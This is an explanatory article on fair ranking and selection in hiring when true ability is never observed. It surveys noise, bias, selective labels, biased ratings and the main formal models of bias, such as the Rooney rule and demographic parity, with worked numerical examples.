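# Fair ranking and selection without ground truth in hiring

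## What would a correct hiring decision be, and why is it never observed?

Fair ranking and selection is the study of how to put people in order, and choose some of them, without placing any group at an unjustified disadvantage. Hiring is the usual example. A recruiter or a piece of software scores each applicant, the scores are sorted into a ranking, and the employer interviews or hires the top k, where k is the number of places. Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025) report in their survey of the field, *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, that an average job posting draws more than 100 candidates. Software now plays a part at every stage they describe: finding applicants, screening them, selecting among them and evaluating the people who get the job. Records from these evaluations are then used to build the next screening tool.

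On the simplest account, every applicant has a true ability, meaning how well they would do the job, and the correct decision is to select the k applicants with the highest true ability. Employers can't see true ability when they choose, so they see only a score that estimates it. Checking the score later requires ground truth, the correct answer to compare it with. Usually only a proxy is available, which is something measurable that stands in for true ability, such as a supervisor's rating.

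The rest of this section uses an invented example in which eight people apply and the employer can interview four. The applicants from group A score 88, 81, 79 and 74. Those from group B, which is underrepresented in the firm, score 72, 70, 67 and 50. The four highest scorers are all from group A. Whether they are the right shortlist depends on what kind of error the scores contain.

### Noise and bias

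Random error, or noise, pushes scores up and down without favouring any group. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give the example of measuring a person's height with a ruler. Each measurement is a little off, but if the errors average zero, the mean of many measurements settles on the true height. Employers rarely measure an applicant often enough for that to happen. If the scores in the pool are accurate only to within 3 points, the applicant on 74 could have a true ability anywhere from 71 to 77, and the applicant on 72 anywhere from 69 to 75, so there is a fair chance that the lower scorer is the better candidate. Salem, Desai and Gupta (2022), in *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back*, describe a similar near-tie, 68 against 67, and object that an employer who picks the higher score will reject the second person every time.

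*Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of language models that screen résumés, found that the same qualifications could lead to different outcomes depending on the order in which the model received the résumés. When the stronger résumé of a pair came first, two of the models were more likely to pick the weaker one. Order is unrelated to ability or group, so it is noise with respect to fairness between groups, but averaging will not remove it unless someone also shuffles the order.

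Bias is error that differs systematically from one group to another. For example, Jacobs and Wallach note that both men and women exaggerate their height on dating websites, but men do so more often and by more. Averaging does not remove bias because the errors do not cancel. Suppose evaluators mark down everyone in group B by the same factor, so that each score is true ability divided by 1.25. The 72 then belongs to someone whose true ability is 90, the best in the pool. A statement like this about how scores differ from ability is a bias assumption. Here 1.25 is the bias factor, written β, and a β of 1 means no bias. Kleinberg and Raghavan built the best-known formal model of this kind in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2018).

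Noise can also differ between groups. In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020), Emelianov and colleagues use "implicit variance" for the case where estimates are right on average for every group but noisier for one group than for another. An employer who picks the highest scores without looking at group can then select too few people from the group with the more precise scores, because noisier scores include more very high ones. They also include more very low ones, but those candidates don't reach the shortlist. So a lopsided shortlist does not by itself establish that any group's scores are too low on average.

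### No single measure captures ability

Unlike height, being a good employee depends partly on how it is measured. Social scientists call it a construct, an abstract quality that people can only infer from things they can observe. Every such inference needs assumptions about how the two are connected. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the websites of 18 companies that sell algorithmic assessments of job applicants and found that the vendors generally let the client decide what to predict. Some clients choose performance reviews, while others choose sales figures or how long people stay, and the same person can do well on one measure and badly on another. The paper concludes that an objective measure of a good employee is impossible even to define, let alone to collect.

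People in medicine have long disagreed about what makes a good doctor. *Artificial or intelligent?*, an article on selecting doctors by machine learning, calls this lack of agreement "the criterion problem". Researchers have often fallen back on supervisors' ratings.

The choice of proxy can itself introduce bias. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of an employer who uses past salary as a proxy for employee quality. Women and members of some racial groups earn less on average, so the employer would score them as lower-quality workers, and the pay gap would lead to a hiring gap. This could happen even if every salary were recorded correctly.

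### Outcomes exist only for the people who got the job

Even employers who have settled on a measure can apply it only to the people they hire. Rejected applicants never do the job, so there is no outcome to record. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, after *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) by Lakkaraju and colleagues. The paper's leading example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases the defendant.

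Outcome data are missing only for rejected applicants, as D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, drawing on his time consulting for a small-loans company. When loan officers had approved an application that the software would have refused, the repayment record showed whether the officers' or the software's decision was right. When the officers had refused an application that the software would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record.

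Suppose a firm hired 10 people and 7 did well. A new ranking of the same applications would have kept 6 of the 10, of whom 5 did well, and replaced the other 4 with people the firm rejected. The new ranking would score anywhere from 5 out of 10, if all 4 replacements failed, to 9 out of 10, if all 4 succeeded. The data can't show whether the new ranking is better than the old method, because the firm has no outcomes for the people only the new ranking would have chosen. This matters for fairness because a technique meant to correct bias works by picking people whom the old process passed over.

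The staff records are also skewed as training data. Raghavan and colleagues point out that a model built on current employees tends to favour applicants who resemble them, and Fabris and colleagues add that biased decisions early in the process leave some groups misrepresented in all later data.

### The people who record outcomes may be biased too

For people who are hired, the usual record of job performance is a supervisor's opinion. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) list job performance among the outcomes that decision-makers care about but cannot observe, and supervisors' reviews as the proxy that models predict instead. They treat errors in the proxy as a separate problem from selective labels. The two problems need separate remedies, because hiring every applicant would supply the missing outcomes but would not correct supervisors' errors.

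Supervisors' ratings of job performance often serve as the standard for judging hiring decisions, but they contain a lot of noise. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) pooled 132 samples and found a correlation of .65 between two raters judging the same worker (.57 for managerial jobs, .68 for others), where 1 would mean full agreement. This correlation doesn't measure bias, because two raters who share a prejudice will agree with each other.

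Benson, Li and Shue (2022), in *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap*, studied 29,809 management-track employees at a large American retail chain, where supervisors rated them each year on past performance and future potential. Women were 7.4% more likely than men to get the top rating for performance, yet 28% less likely to get the top rating for potential. Compared with men who had the same ratings, women earned higher performance ratings the following year and were less likely to leave. Supervisors still rated their potential lower the next time. In the final version, Benson and colleagues (2025) attribute the gap to stereotyping and to managers' efforts to keep employees who might quit, more of whom were men.

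This is strong evidence that the potential ratings were biased, but it uses one set of supervisors' ratings to check another. To address this, Benson and colleagues looked at sales workers whose actual sales figures they had, and women also did better there. Most employers have no such second measure for most jobs.

Past hiring decisions are no safer as a proxy. Salem and colleagues describe a screening tool that Amazon developed but never used. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's" because it had learned from the company's earlier hiring.

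### Relevance is a proxy as well

Much research on fair ranking seems to avoid this problem by starting from a number called relevance, which search engines also use to order their results. It asks that each person in a ranking receive exposure (attention from the people searching) in proportion to their relevance. On a recruiter's search page, a candidate twice as relevant as another should get twice the attention. Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023), in *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, object that this approach uses relevance as a proxy for worthiness, and that the field adopted it largely for convenience. Worthiness is itself ambiguous, because job seekers benefit from being seen by employers likely to hire them, while employers benefit from seeing qualified people who will stay, and these goals could call for different rankings.

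They set out five conditions that relevance scores should meet before anyone uses them this way:

- *Credibility*: worthier items get higher scores.
- *Consistency*: the scores settle down as data accumulate.
- *Stability*: repeated runs give similar scores.
- *Comparability*: ratios between scores match ratios of worthiness.
- *Availability*: unbiased scores exist for every item.

Balagopalan and colleagues then simulated a system that infers relevance from users' clicks, as real platforms often do, on two synthetic datasets and one of Wikimedia articles. The first three conditions held. Comparability failed for individuals: the rank correlation between inferred and true relevance was 0.09, 0.23 and 0.27 on the three datasets, below the fairly lenient threshold of 0.3, although group averages were about right. Availability also failed, because the inferred scores followed a different distribution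 from the true ones. Replacing true relevance with inferred relevance changed the fairness measurements, usually by a small amount. None of the data came from hiring, so the errors could be larger or smaller there. They could measure these errors only because they assumed that the labels in their datasets were proportional to worthiness, which a hiring platform cannot check.

### Two difficulties

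Salem and colleagues note in a footnote that assumptions about bias are hard to justify empirically, because a candidate's true ability is "never truly known", especially if the candidate is not hired. They add that techniques for reducing bias are hard to assess, because without ground truth no one can say how good any decision was. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) makes the same point about human evaluators, whose judgements are just as hard to check against real hiring data.

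A mitigation technique is any change to data, scores or selection rules meant to reduce the effect of bias, and a few such techniques come up often.

- The *Rooney rule*, named after a National Football League policy on interviewing head coaches, requires a shortlist to include at least one candidate from an underrepresented group. The league raised the number to two in 2020, as *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias in the Long Term* (2020) records.
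- *Demographic parity* requires every group to have the same selection rate, the share of its candidates who are selected.
- The *four-fifths rule*, from United States federal guidelines of 1978, is looser. It compares each group's selection rate with that of the most successful group, and treats a ratio (the impact ratio) below 0.8 as a warning sign.
- *Score adjustment* changes the scores of one group to undo a supposed bias, for instance by multiplying them by β.
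- *Score ranges* replace each score with an interval believed to contain the candidate's true ability. Candidates whose intervals overlap go unranked against each other, which leaves a partial order.

These give different shortlists when applied to the pool of eight. The last two columns show the total true ability of the four people chosen, first assuming that the scores are accurate, then assuming that group B's scores equal true ability divided by 1.25.

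| Rule | Scores of those interviewed | Total if scores are accurate | Total if β = 1.25 for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 88, 81, 79, 74 | 322 | 322 |
| Rooney rule | 88, 81, 79, 72 | 320 | 338 |
| Demographic parity or four-fifths rule | 88, 81, 72, 70 | 311 | 347 |
| Score adjustment by 1.25 | 88, 72, 70, 67 | 297 | 349 |
| Score ranges of ±3 | 88, 81, 79, and one of 74, 72 or 70 | 318 to 322 | 322 to 338 |

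If the scores are accurate, leaving them alone is the best policy in the table and adjusting them is the worst. If β is 1.25, the order is reversed. The employer's records would contain the same eight scores in both cases, and the employer would observe interviews and later job outcomes only for the people it shortlisted.

An employer can always measure selection rates. Raghavan and colleagues found that all the vendors who made concrete claims about removing bias based them on these rates, claiming either equal outcomes or compliance with the four-fifths rule. Such a claim is easy to verify, but verifying it doesn't establish whether the people selected would have done the job best.

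## What do the main models of bias assume, and what does each recommend?

Hiring records don't show applicants' true ability, so to judge a shortlist by more than its selection rates, researchers have to assume how scores depart from that ability. They then prove which selection rule would choose the best people if the assumption were true. The models' recommendations differ and sometimes contradict each other, so an employer has to ask whether a model's assumption fits its own evaluators.

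### A constant markdown for one group

Kleinberg and Raghavan model a committee that picks k applicants to interview from n majority applicants and αn minority applicants, where α is at most 1. True ability follows the same distribution in both groups. The committee sees the majority's ability correctly, divides each minority applicant's ability by β, and picks the k applicants with the highest resulting scores. Because the committee either does not know about its bias or cannot correct it, Kleinberg and Raghavan ask whether imposing the Rooney rule would raise the total true ability of the people chosen.

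Ability follows a power law in which the chance that an applicant's ability exceeds t is t^−(1+δ), for t of 1 or more. The smaller δ is, the further the top few applicants are above everyone else. With δ = 1, one applicant in four exceeds 2 and one in a hundred exceeds 10. Kleinberg and Raghavan chose this shape because citations, downloads and sales by authors and performers roughly follow it.

The rule does nothing if the committee would have picked a minority applicant anyway. Otherwise it replaces the lowest-ranked of the k chosen applicants with the best minority applicant. The committee's ranking shows only that the minority applicant's ability, divided by β, is below the other person's, so whether the swap is good depends on β. The minority applicant probably is weaker if β is barely above 1, but the ranking is very weak evidence of who is stronger if β is large.

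Their main theorem locates the point where the balance tips. For k = 2 and a large enough pool, the Rooney rule raises expected total ability if and only if φ is greater than 1, where

φ = α^(1/(1+δ)) × [1 − (1 + 1/c)^(−r) × (1 + r/(1 + c))] ÷ [r × (1 + c)^(−1−r)]

with c = α/β^(1+δ) and r = δ/(1+δ). In words, φ is the average ability of the person the rule brings in, divided by the average ability of the person it displaces, counting only the cases where it makes a difference. It always rises with β. The formula assumes many applicants, but with n = 50 the error is already only about 1%.

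For δ = 1 the expression simplifies to φ = 2√α × [(1 + c)^1.5 − √c × (c + 1.5)], with c = α/β². Solving φ = 1 gives the amount of bias at which the rule starts to pay:

| Size of the minority pool relative to the majority pool | The rule raises expected ability if β exceeds |
|---|---|
| Equal | 1.85 |
| One half | 2.86 |
| Three tenths | 8.9 |
| One fifth | No value is enough |

So moderate bias does not justify the rule here, even with equal pools. At β = 1.25, φ is about 0.78, so the person brought in has on average 78% of the ability of the person displaced. The Rooney rule helped at β = 1.25 in the pool of eight applicants above, but there it replaced a 72 with a 74. Under a power law, the top applicants are usually far apart, and a markdown by a factor of 1.25 seldom reverses their true order.

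The last row of the table is easiest to follow if β is infinite, so that the committee ranks every majority applicant above every minority applicant. Let z be the expected ability of the best majority applicant. With δ = 1, the second-best majority applicant has an expected ability of 0.5z, and the best applicant from a pool one fifth the size has an expected ability of √0.2 × z, or about 0.45z. Swapping the second for the first therefore lowers the expected ability of the group selected, however unfair the ranking was. The swap raises it only when α is above 1/4.

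Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if the rule improves the selection with k places, it also does so with k + 1. With three places, the rule displaces only the third-best majority applicant, worth 0.375z, so for the pool of one fifth it improves the selection once β exceeds about 4.6.

These are averages, which can differ from the chance that a swap brings in the better person. With equal pools and β = 1.85, that chance is about 58%, but the expected gain is still zero because a bad swap loses more on average than a good one gains.

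Much depends on the assumption that ability follows a power law, which is a claim about the job as much as about the applicants. Kleinberg and Raghavan also examine jobs in which ability has a ceiling. With two places, equal pools and any bias that keeps the perceived ability of minority applicants a fixed distance below that ceiling, the Rooney rule helps whenever the pool is large enough. In a large pool the committee will almost certainly pass over every minority applicant, so being passed over gives almost no information about their ability. The rule then replaces the second-best of one group with the best of another group of the same size, which is a gain on average. The case for the rule is therefore stronger in jobs where nobody can be ten times as good as anyone else than in hiring research stars.

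Wennerås and Wold's *Nepotism and Sexism in Peer-Review* (1997) is cited as evidence that evaluators mark people down in this way. It compared the competence scores that reviewers gave applicants for postdoctoral fellowships from the Swedish Medical Research Council with the applicants' publication records. A woman had to be about 2.5 times as productive as the average man to get the same competence score. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias in the Long Term* also cites research finding that women in managerial positions need roughly twice as much evidence of competence as men. If either number were a β, it would exceed the threshold for equal pools but fall below the threshold for a pool half the size. But publications are a proxy for ability, and a ratio measured against the average man does not establish that reviewers divide every woman's ability by the same number.

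Kleinberg and Raghavan also assume that both groups have the same distribution of ability. They argue that in many settings the real differences seem small next to the effects of bias, and that equal distributions are the natural case to understand first. Their method for estimating β from a firm's past hires relies on both this assumption and the power law.

### Unbiased scores with unequal noise

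Emelianov and colleagues assume no markdown. In their model, true ability follows the same normal (bell-shaped) distribution in both groups, and only the size of the noise in the scores differs. It might differ, for example, because evaluators who have seen few women in a senior role may judge women candidates less precisely, though not more harshly. The employer doesn't know how large the noise is or that it differs between the groups.

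Suppose the two groups are equally large, true ability has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1, and the employer selects 10% of all applicants. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 0.2 in the other. Scores then have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1) = 1.41 in the noisy group and √(1 + 0.04) = 1.02 in the precise group. To select 10% overall with a single cut-off, the employer must set it 1.55 above the average score. The employer then selects 13.6% of the noisy group and 6.4% of the precise group, an impact ratio of 0.47, although the groups are equally able.

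The employer treats two applicants who both score exactly at the cut-off of 1.55 as tied, but if one is from the noisy group and the other from the precise group, the second is probably much better. In the noisy group, half of the variation in scores is noise, so the best guess at the applicant's true ability is half of 1.55, or 0.78. In the precise group, the best guess is 1.55 ÷ 1.04, or 1.49. Any rule that moves places towards the precise group will therefore improve the selection. Demographic parity does so by raising the noisy group's cut-off to 1.81 and lowering the precise group's to 1.31.

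| Rule | Share selected, noisy group | Share selected, precise group | Average true ability of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 13.6% | 6.4% | 1.39 |
| Four-fifths rule | 11.1% | 8.9% | 1.46 |
| Demographic parity | 10% | 10% | 1.48 |
| Best possible, knowing the noise | 6.4% | 13.6% | 1.51 |

Emelianov and colleagues prove that the order of the first three rows holds generally. Unless the employer selects exactly half of the applicants, demographic parity beats every looser version of the rule, and the looser versions are never worse than a single cut-off. The best possible rule reverses the original imbalance, but it requires the employer to know how noisy the scores are. Demographic parity gets most of the gain without that knowledge.

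These results depend on which group has noisier scores, not on which group is the minority. If evaluators have less experience of minority applicants, the minority's scores will be noisier. An employer that selects fewer than half of applicants using one cut-off will then select too many from the minority, and requiring parity will reduce the number selected from that group. The effect reverses when the employer selects more than half, because the noisier group also has more very low scores.

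Parity can lower the quality of a selection if the groups differ in true ability. Emelianov and colleagues tested it on the 2009 scores of 384,977 students in an entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges, treating the exam score as true ability and adding artificial noise. More men than women had very high scores. Parity lowered the quality of a small selection by around 2% when the noise was similar for both groups, but raised it by up to 30% when the women's scores were much noisier than the men's.

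Parity on the shortlist carries a second risk when interviews follow and reveal true ability. In a simulation where the employer hires 10% of applicants, parity helped when the shortlist was not much longer than the number of hires. For shortlists of roughly 20% to 50% of applicants, it lowered quality by at most 2%. When interviews cost little, an employer can take more chances on applicants whose high scores are noisy. Parity on a longer shortlist could also leave the final hires less balanced than they would be with no rule.

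### Training records that are wrong or missing

Bias can enter through a committee's scores or through the records of past employees from which software learns to produce scores. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) studies bias in such records. Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, describes their model as one in which some people in the disadvantaged group have the wrong label (the recorded outcome) and others are missing from the data.

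Blum and Stangl recommend training the software under a constraint called equal opportunity. Among people whose recorded outcome is good, the software must accept the same share of each group. They proved that, under certain conditions, software trained this way on badly damaged data will make the same decisions as the most accurate software trained on undamaged data.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two groups are the same size, and half the people in each have a strong test result. In both groups, 80% of those with strong results would do the job well, as would 20% of the rest. Supervisors record everyone in group A correctly but wrongly record half of the good performers in group B as poor. In the records, only 40% of group B's strong testers did well. Software built only for accuracy predicts the more likely outcome, so it accepts group A's strong testers and rejects everyone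 in group B. Its decisions match the records 77.5% of the time but are actually correct only 65% of the time.

With the equal opportunity constraint, accepting group A's strong testers means accepting 80% of that group's good performers. The software must therefore also accept 80% of group B's recorded good performers, and it loses the least accuracy by accepting group B's strong testers. Its accuracy on the records falls to 72.5%, but its true accuracy rises to 80%. An employer checking only its own records would conclude that the constraint had lowered accuracy by five points, when it had raised true accuracy by fifteen.

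The constraint works because the supervisors' errors fall at random among group B's good performers. Those who keep their good label are a representative sample, so 80% have strong test results, as in the true data. If supervisors were hardest on the strong testers, the sample would be skewed and the constraint would push the software toward the wrong selections. The constraint also fails when errors are very common. In this example, once supervisors mislabel more than 75% of group B's good performers, the software does best on the records by rejecting everyone in both groups, which also satisfies the constraint.

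Sharma extends the result to any distribution of data and any family of models, if the most accurate model is itself fair by the equal opportunity standard and meets a robustness condition. The fairness condition is an empirical claim, and it could fail if the test identified good performers better in one group than in the other. The most accurate model would then accept different shares of good performers from the two groups, and the constraint would move the software away from that model. The missing records are also a problem, because earlier screeners did not reject people at random.

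### Whole rankings and repeated decisions

Recruiters often want a ranked list because they call the people at the top first. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2020) extended the markdown model from choosing a set of candidates to ranking all of them. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias in the Long Term* describes their work as showing that simple constraints on the ranking raise its true quality. Such a constraint might require at least one candidate from group B among the first two, at least two among the first four, and so on down the list.

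Constraints of this kind suit the markdown assumption because dividing all of a group's scores by the same number doesn't change the order within the group. The employer only needs to know how many places each group should get at each depth, and can fill them in score order without estimating β. If the groups are equally able, each should get places roughly in proportion to its size. For the pool of eight, the constraint just described gives the order 88, 72, 81, 70, 79, 67, 74, 50. The first four are the people demographic parity selected earlier, so the gain if β is 1.25 and the loss if there is no bias are also the same.

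Candidates can belong to several groups at once, and the simplest way to extend the model is to multiply the markdowns. If evaluators divide the scores of women by 1.25 and those of a racial minority by 1.25, they divide the scores of women in that minority by about 1.56. Reserving places for women will not fix this by itself, because evaluators will still rank women in the minority below other women of equal ability, and most of the reserved places will go to women outside the minority.

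*The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias in the Long Term* models a panel that hires repeatedly. After each round, the panel learns the true ability of the people it chose and adjusts its bias. Without the Rooney rule, it rarely picks anyone from the underrepresented group and so has little to learn from, and its bias shrinks at a rate of roughly 1/n, where n is the number of applicants. If the rule reserves ℓ of the k places, the rate is roughly 1/(k − ℓ + 1), regardless of the number of applicants. With 100 applicants and one of five places reserved, that is about 1/5 per round instead of 1/100.

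The paper also reports an experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Participants repeatedly picked coloured tiles. The displayed values were too low for tiles of one colour, and participants saw the true values after each round. Those under the rule chose more tiles of the undervalued colour than it required, without losing much value.

The result depends on accurate feedback. Since the model allows only undervaluation, the panel can learn from each round only that it was too harsh. Real panels learn about their hires through supervisors' ratings, which may not correct the panel's bias if the supervisors share it.

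### Candidates, rival employers and the cost of interviews

Three papers from 2025 drop simplifications that the earlier models share.

One assumption in these models is that applicants have a fixed ability and make no choices. *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead lets them decide how hard to prepare. The selection is fair in that evaluators see everyone's merit exactly and both groups start with the same ability, but one group expects to gain less from being selected, perhaps because it expects lower pay afterwards. With many applicants, each one chooses between preparing just enough to reach the winning score and not preparing at all.

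Suppose the two groups are equally large, one applicant in ten gets a place, and the values that members of the advantaged group put on a place are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the disadvantaged group's values are spread evenly from 0 to 0.9, the formula that Celis and colleagues derive gives selection rates of 14.7% for the advantaged group and 5.3% for the disadvantaged group. If the disadvantaged group's values only go up to 0.8, nobody in that group prepares or is selected. To meet the four-fifths rule, those values would have to go up to at least 0.976. Very small differences in how much the groups value a place therefore have large effects on selection rates when places are scarce.

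There is no measurement error here, so multiplying the disadvantaged group's scores by some β to correct one would be a mistake. Celis and colleagues recommend making the job worth more to the group that expects less from it, for instance through flexible hours or affordable childcare, or else selecting more people, though this lowers the average merit of those selected.

They also fitted the model to India's 2024 engineering entrance exam, in which 28.9% of men and 19.4% of women qualified. Assuming that the whole gap comes from expectations, the fit implies that women valued success at about 88% of what men did. In this case, under the costs they assumed, selecting more people was the cheaper remedy up to a ratio of 0.92 between the groups' rates, and raising the value of a place was cheaper beyond it. Setting a separate selection rate for each group equalises the rates immediately. It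 also gives the disadvantaged group a lower threshold and so, on average, more reason to prepare.

Applicants usually apply to more than one employer. Kumar and Vishnoi (2025), in *Matchings Under Biased and Correlated Evaluations*, model two institutions that both undervalue one group. Every applicant prefers the first institution, which judges a single quality, while the second judges a mixture of that quality and another one. Kumar and Vishnoi show that under moderate bias, the less the two institutions' criteria have in common, the fewer members of the undervalued group get a place anywhere, even though different criteria might seem to give them another chance.

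For instance, suppose the two groups are the same size, each of two employers has places for 10% of all applicants, and the bias factor is 1.18. The disadvantaged group's selection rate is then 51% of the other group's if both employers use the same criterion, and 22% if their criteria are unrelated. The gap is smaller with a shared criterion because the second employer hires from the next tier down, where the bar is lower and the bias in scores excludes fewer people. With an unrelated criterion, it looks for a new set of top scorers, and the bias has its largest effect near the top.

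An employer association could align its members' criteria, or have each institution reserve places in proportion to group size, which equalises the groups' selection rates regardless of the bias and the overlap. Aligning criteria is riskier because, when bias is so heavy that the preferred institution takes nobody from the disadvantaged group, more alignment can reduce that group's share. This comparison covers only representation, not the ability of the people selected.

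The remaining simplification is that evaluating people costs nothing. *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (Aminian, Manshadi and Niazadeh, 2025) starts from a classic problem in economics in which a searcher pays to open boxes one at a time and can stop on finding a good enough one. For an employer, opening a box means interviewing a candidate. The best policy gives each candidate an index, the value at which the expected gain from interviewing them equals the cost. The employer interviews from the highest index down and, if it has one place to fill, stops once the value of the best person found exceeds the highest index left.

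A small markdown can greatly reduce a group's chance of being interviewed in such a search. Suppose an interview costs 2 points and a group A candidate's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, which gives an index of 80. Evaluators who divide group B's values by 1.25 expect them to range from 0 to 80, which gives an index of 62. With one place and ten group A candidates, the employer will interview someone from group B only if all ten turn out to be below 62, which has less than a 1% chance of happening.

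Aminian and colleagues add constraints that must hold on average over many searches, such as equal expected numbers of hires from two groups. They prove that the best policy under a single such constraint is still an index policy, after a simple adjustment. To equalise hires, the employer adds the same amount to the value of every candidate in one group and subtracts it from the value of every candidate in the other, which keeps the interview order within each group. To equalise interviews instead, the employer adjusts the interview costs, which can change the order within a group.

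Their simulations used synthetic data in which one group's observed values were its true quality scaled down by a constant factor. Requiring parity did little harm even when candidates were judged by the biased values, and it could make the search more efficient when candidates were judged by true quality. Under very heavy bias, though, strict parity sometimes left places unfilled. For such cases they suggest a quota, a carefully chosen minimum share of hires from the minority group.

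### Where the recommendations conflict

The models give different estimates for a group B candidate who scores 80 in a field where the average true ability is 60. If evaluators divide group B's true ability by 1.25, the candidate's true ability is 100. If the scores are unbiased but half of their variation is noise, the best estimate is 70. If the scores are exact and group B is scarce because it expects less from the job, the candidate's true ability is 80. An employer who adopts the wrong model may adjust the score in the wrong direction, or adjust a score that was already correct.

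The models lead to the same recommendation more often for quotas than for scores. Reserving places for an underselected group improves the selection when that group's scores are heavily marked down, and also when the noise is in the other group's scores. This works without knowing β or the size of the noise. Reserving places makes the selection worse when the groups truly differ in the ability measured, or when the bias is too small for the size of the pool.

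| Model | What it assumes | What it recommends | When that does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and Raghavan | Equal ability; evaluators divide one group's scores by β | Rooney rule | Mild bias, or a small minority pool: with two places and δ = 1, a quarter of the majority's size or less |
| Emelianov and colleagues | Equal ability; unbiased scores, noisier for one group | Demographic parity | Ability differs and noise does not; or a mid-length shortlist precedes accurate interviews |
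| *Recovering from Biased Data* | Wrong labels or missing people in one group's records, at random | Equal opportunity constraint in training | Errors concentrate on the strongest people, or the most accurate model is not fair by this standard |
| Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi | The markdown model, applied to a full ranking | Minimum numbers from each group at each depth | No bias, or groups that differ in ability |
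| *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias in the Long Term* | The panel learns the true ability of those it picks | Rooney rule in every round | Biased feedback removes the learning benefit, leaving any cost of the rule |
| Celis and colleagues | Exact scores; one group expects less from the job | Raise the job's value to that group, or select more people | Selecting more people lowers their average merit |
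| Kumar and Vishnoi | Two employers mark down the same group and share some criteria | Reserved places, or more closely aligned criteria | Alignment can reduce the group's share when bias is very heavy |
| Aminian and colleagues | Interviews cost money; in the simulations, scores mark one group down | Parity or a quota that holds on average | Strict parity can leave places empty when bias is very heavy |

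## Why can hiring data not show which assumption is true?

An employer usually can't tell from its records of scores, hires and ratings which of these models fits its evaluators, because different combinations of ability and bias can produce the same numbers. Statisticians call a quantity "not identified" when different values of it would produce exactly the same data. Collecting more of these records doesn't solve the problem.

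### Two worlds with the same scores

Suppose there are two equally large groups of applicants, A and B. Scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, but the average is 0 in group A and −0.5 in group B. In World 1, the groups are equally able and evaluators mark every B applicant down by 0.5. In World 2, B applicants are on average 0.5 less able and every score is exact.

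| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, A and B | 0 and −0.5 | 0 and −0.5 |
| Share selected when the employer takes the top 10% by score, A and B | 14.2% and 5.8% | 14.2% and 5.8% |
| Average true ability of all applicants, A and B | 0 and 0 | 0 and −0.5 |
| Average true ability of those selected, A and B | 1.58 and 2.00 | 1.58 and 1.50 |

The two worlds differ only in the last two rows, which the employer doesn't see. The impact ratio is 0.41 in both, so the shortlist fails the four-fifths rule whether or not anyone is biased.

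The 0.5 gap between the groups' average scores is the gap in true ability plus the markdown of group B's scores. The data determine only this sum, so many combinations of the two are possible. Group A could be more able by 0.2, with a markdown of 0.3, or group B could be more able by 0.3, with a markdown of 0.8.

### More data of the same kind

With 100 applicants from each group, the employer's estimate of the score gap has a standard error of about 0.14. With a million from each, the standard error falls to about 0.001, but the employer still cannot tell how much of the gap comes from ability and how much from bias. Each score is as probable in one world as in the other, so someone who starts by thinking the two worlds are equally likely should still think so after seeing all two million scores.

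Averaging the scores of more evaluators doesn't reduce a bias they all share. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) shows that averaging reduces biases that vary between evaluators only to the extent that the evaluators are independent. If the correlation between their biases is 0.9, perhaps because they had the same training, twelve evaluators reduce bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones, while the noise falls to 0.29 of a single evaluator's. The panel's scores therefore look much more reliable but are almost as biased as one evaluator's.

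Test designers face the same difficulty with individual questions. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of methods for finding unfair test questions, distinguishes a real difference between groups in the quality being tested from a difference in how a question measures it. Analysts usually separate the two using anchors, questions they trust to work the same way for everyone. Suppose that 5 questions in a test of 40 are unusually hard for group B compared with the other 35. An analyst who trusts the 35 will flag the 5. But if all 40 questions are harder for group B by the same amount, the results look the same as if group B had lower ability. According to the review, when the anchors are in doubt, analysts need some other way to tell unfair questions from a real difference between groups.

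Data can still rule out some combinations of assumptions. If the groups are equally able and evaluators divide group B's scores by 1.25, then B's scores should be both lower and less spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.8 instead of 1. An employer that finds equal spreads has evidence against that pair of assumptions, but it could still assume the markdown if it also assumed that ability varies more in group B. *How to be fair?* (2024) works through a similar case in which both groups deserve good labels at the same rate, but biased labelling has distorted the records. For one small dataset, the common rate could have been anything from one third to two thirds. For another, it was improbable that the data had arisen this way.

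### Ratings and past decisions

Accurate records of job performance would show which of the two worlds is the real one. In World 1, B applicants must reach the cut-off despite the markdown, so B hires are better on average than A hires, at 2.00 against 1.58. In World 2, B hires are slightly worse than A hires, at 1.50. But if supervisors in World 1 also mark B employees down by 0.5, the average rating of B hires falls to 1.50. The ratings then match those that accurate supervisors would give in World 2.

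Software trained to predict biased ratings learns their bias. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) explains that the software can still appear to pass a fairness test if the test relies on the same ratings. Customers' ratings of workers can pass on bias in the same way, according to *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019).

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) explains how biased hiring can produce software biased in the opposite direction. A manager who demands more from Black applicants hires fewer of them, but those hired are stronger in ways that the recorded data don't capture. If the firm measures productivity accurately, software trained on its employees will then overestimate Black applicants and recommend more of them. The more biased the manager, the larger this effect. An employer would therefore need to know how its records arose before it could tell which way to correct its software.

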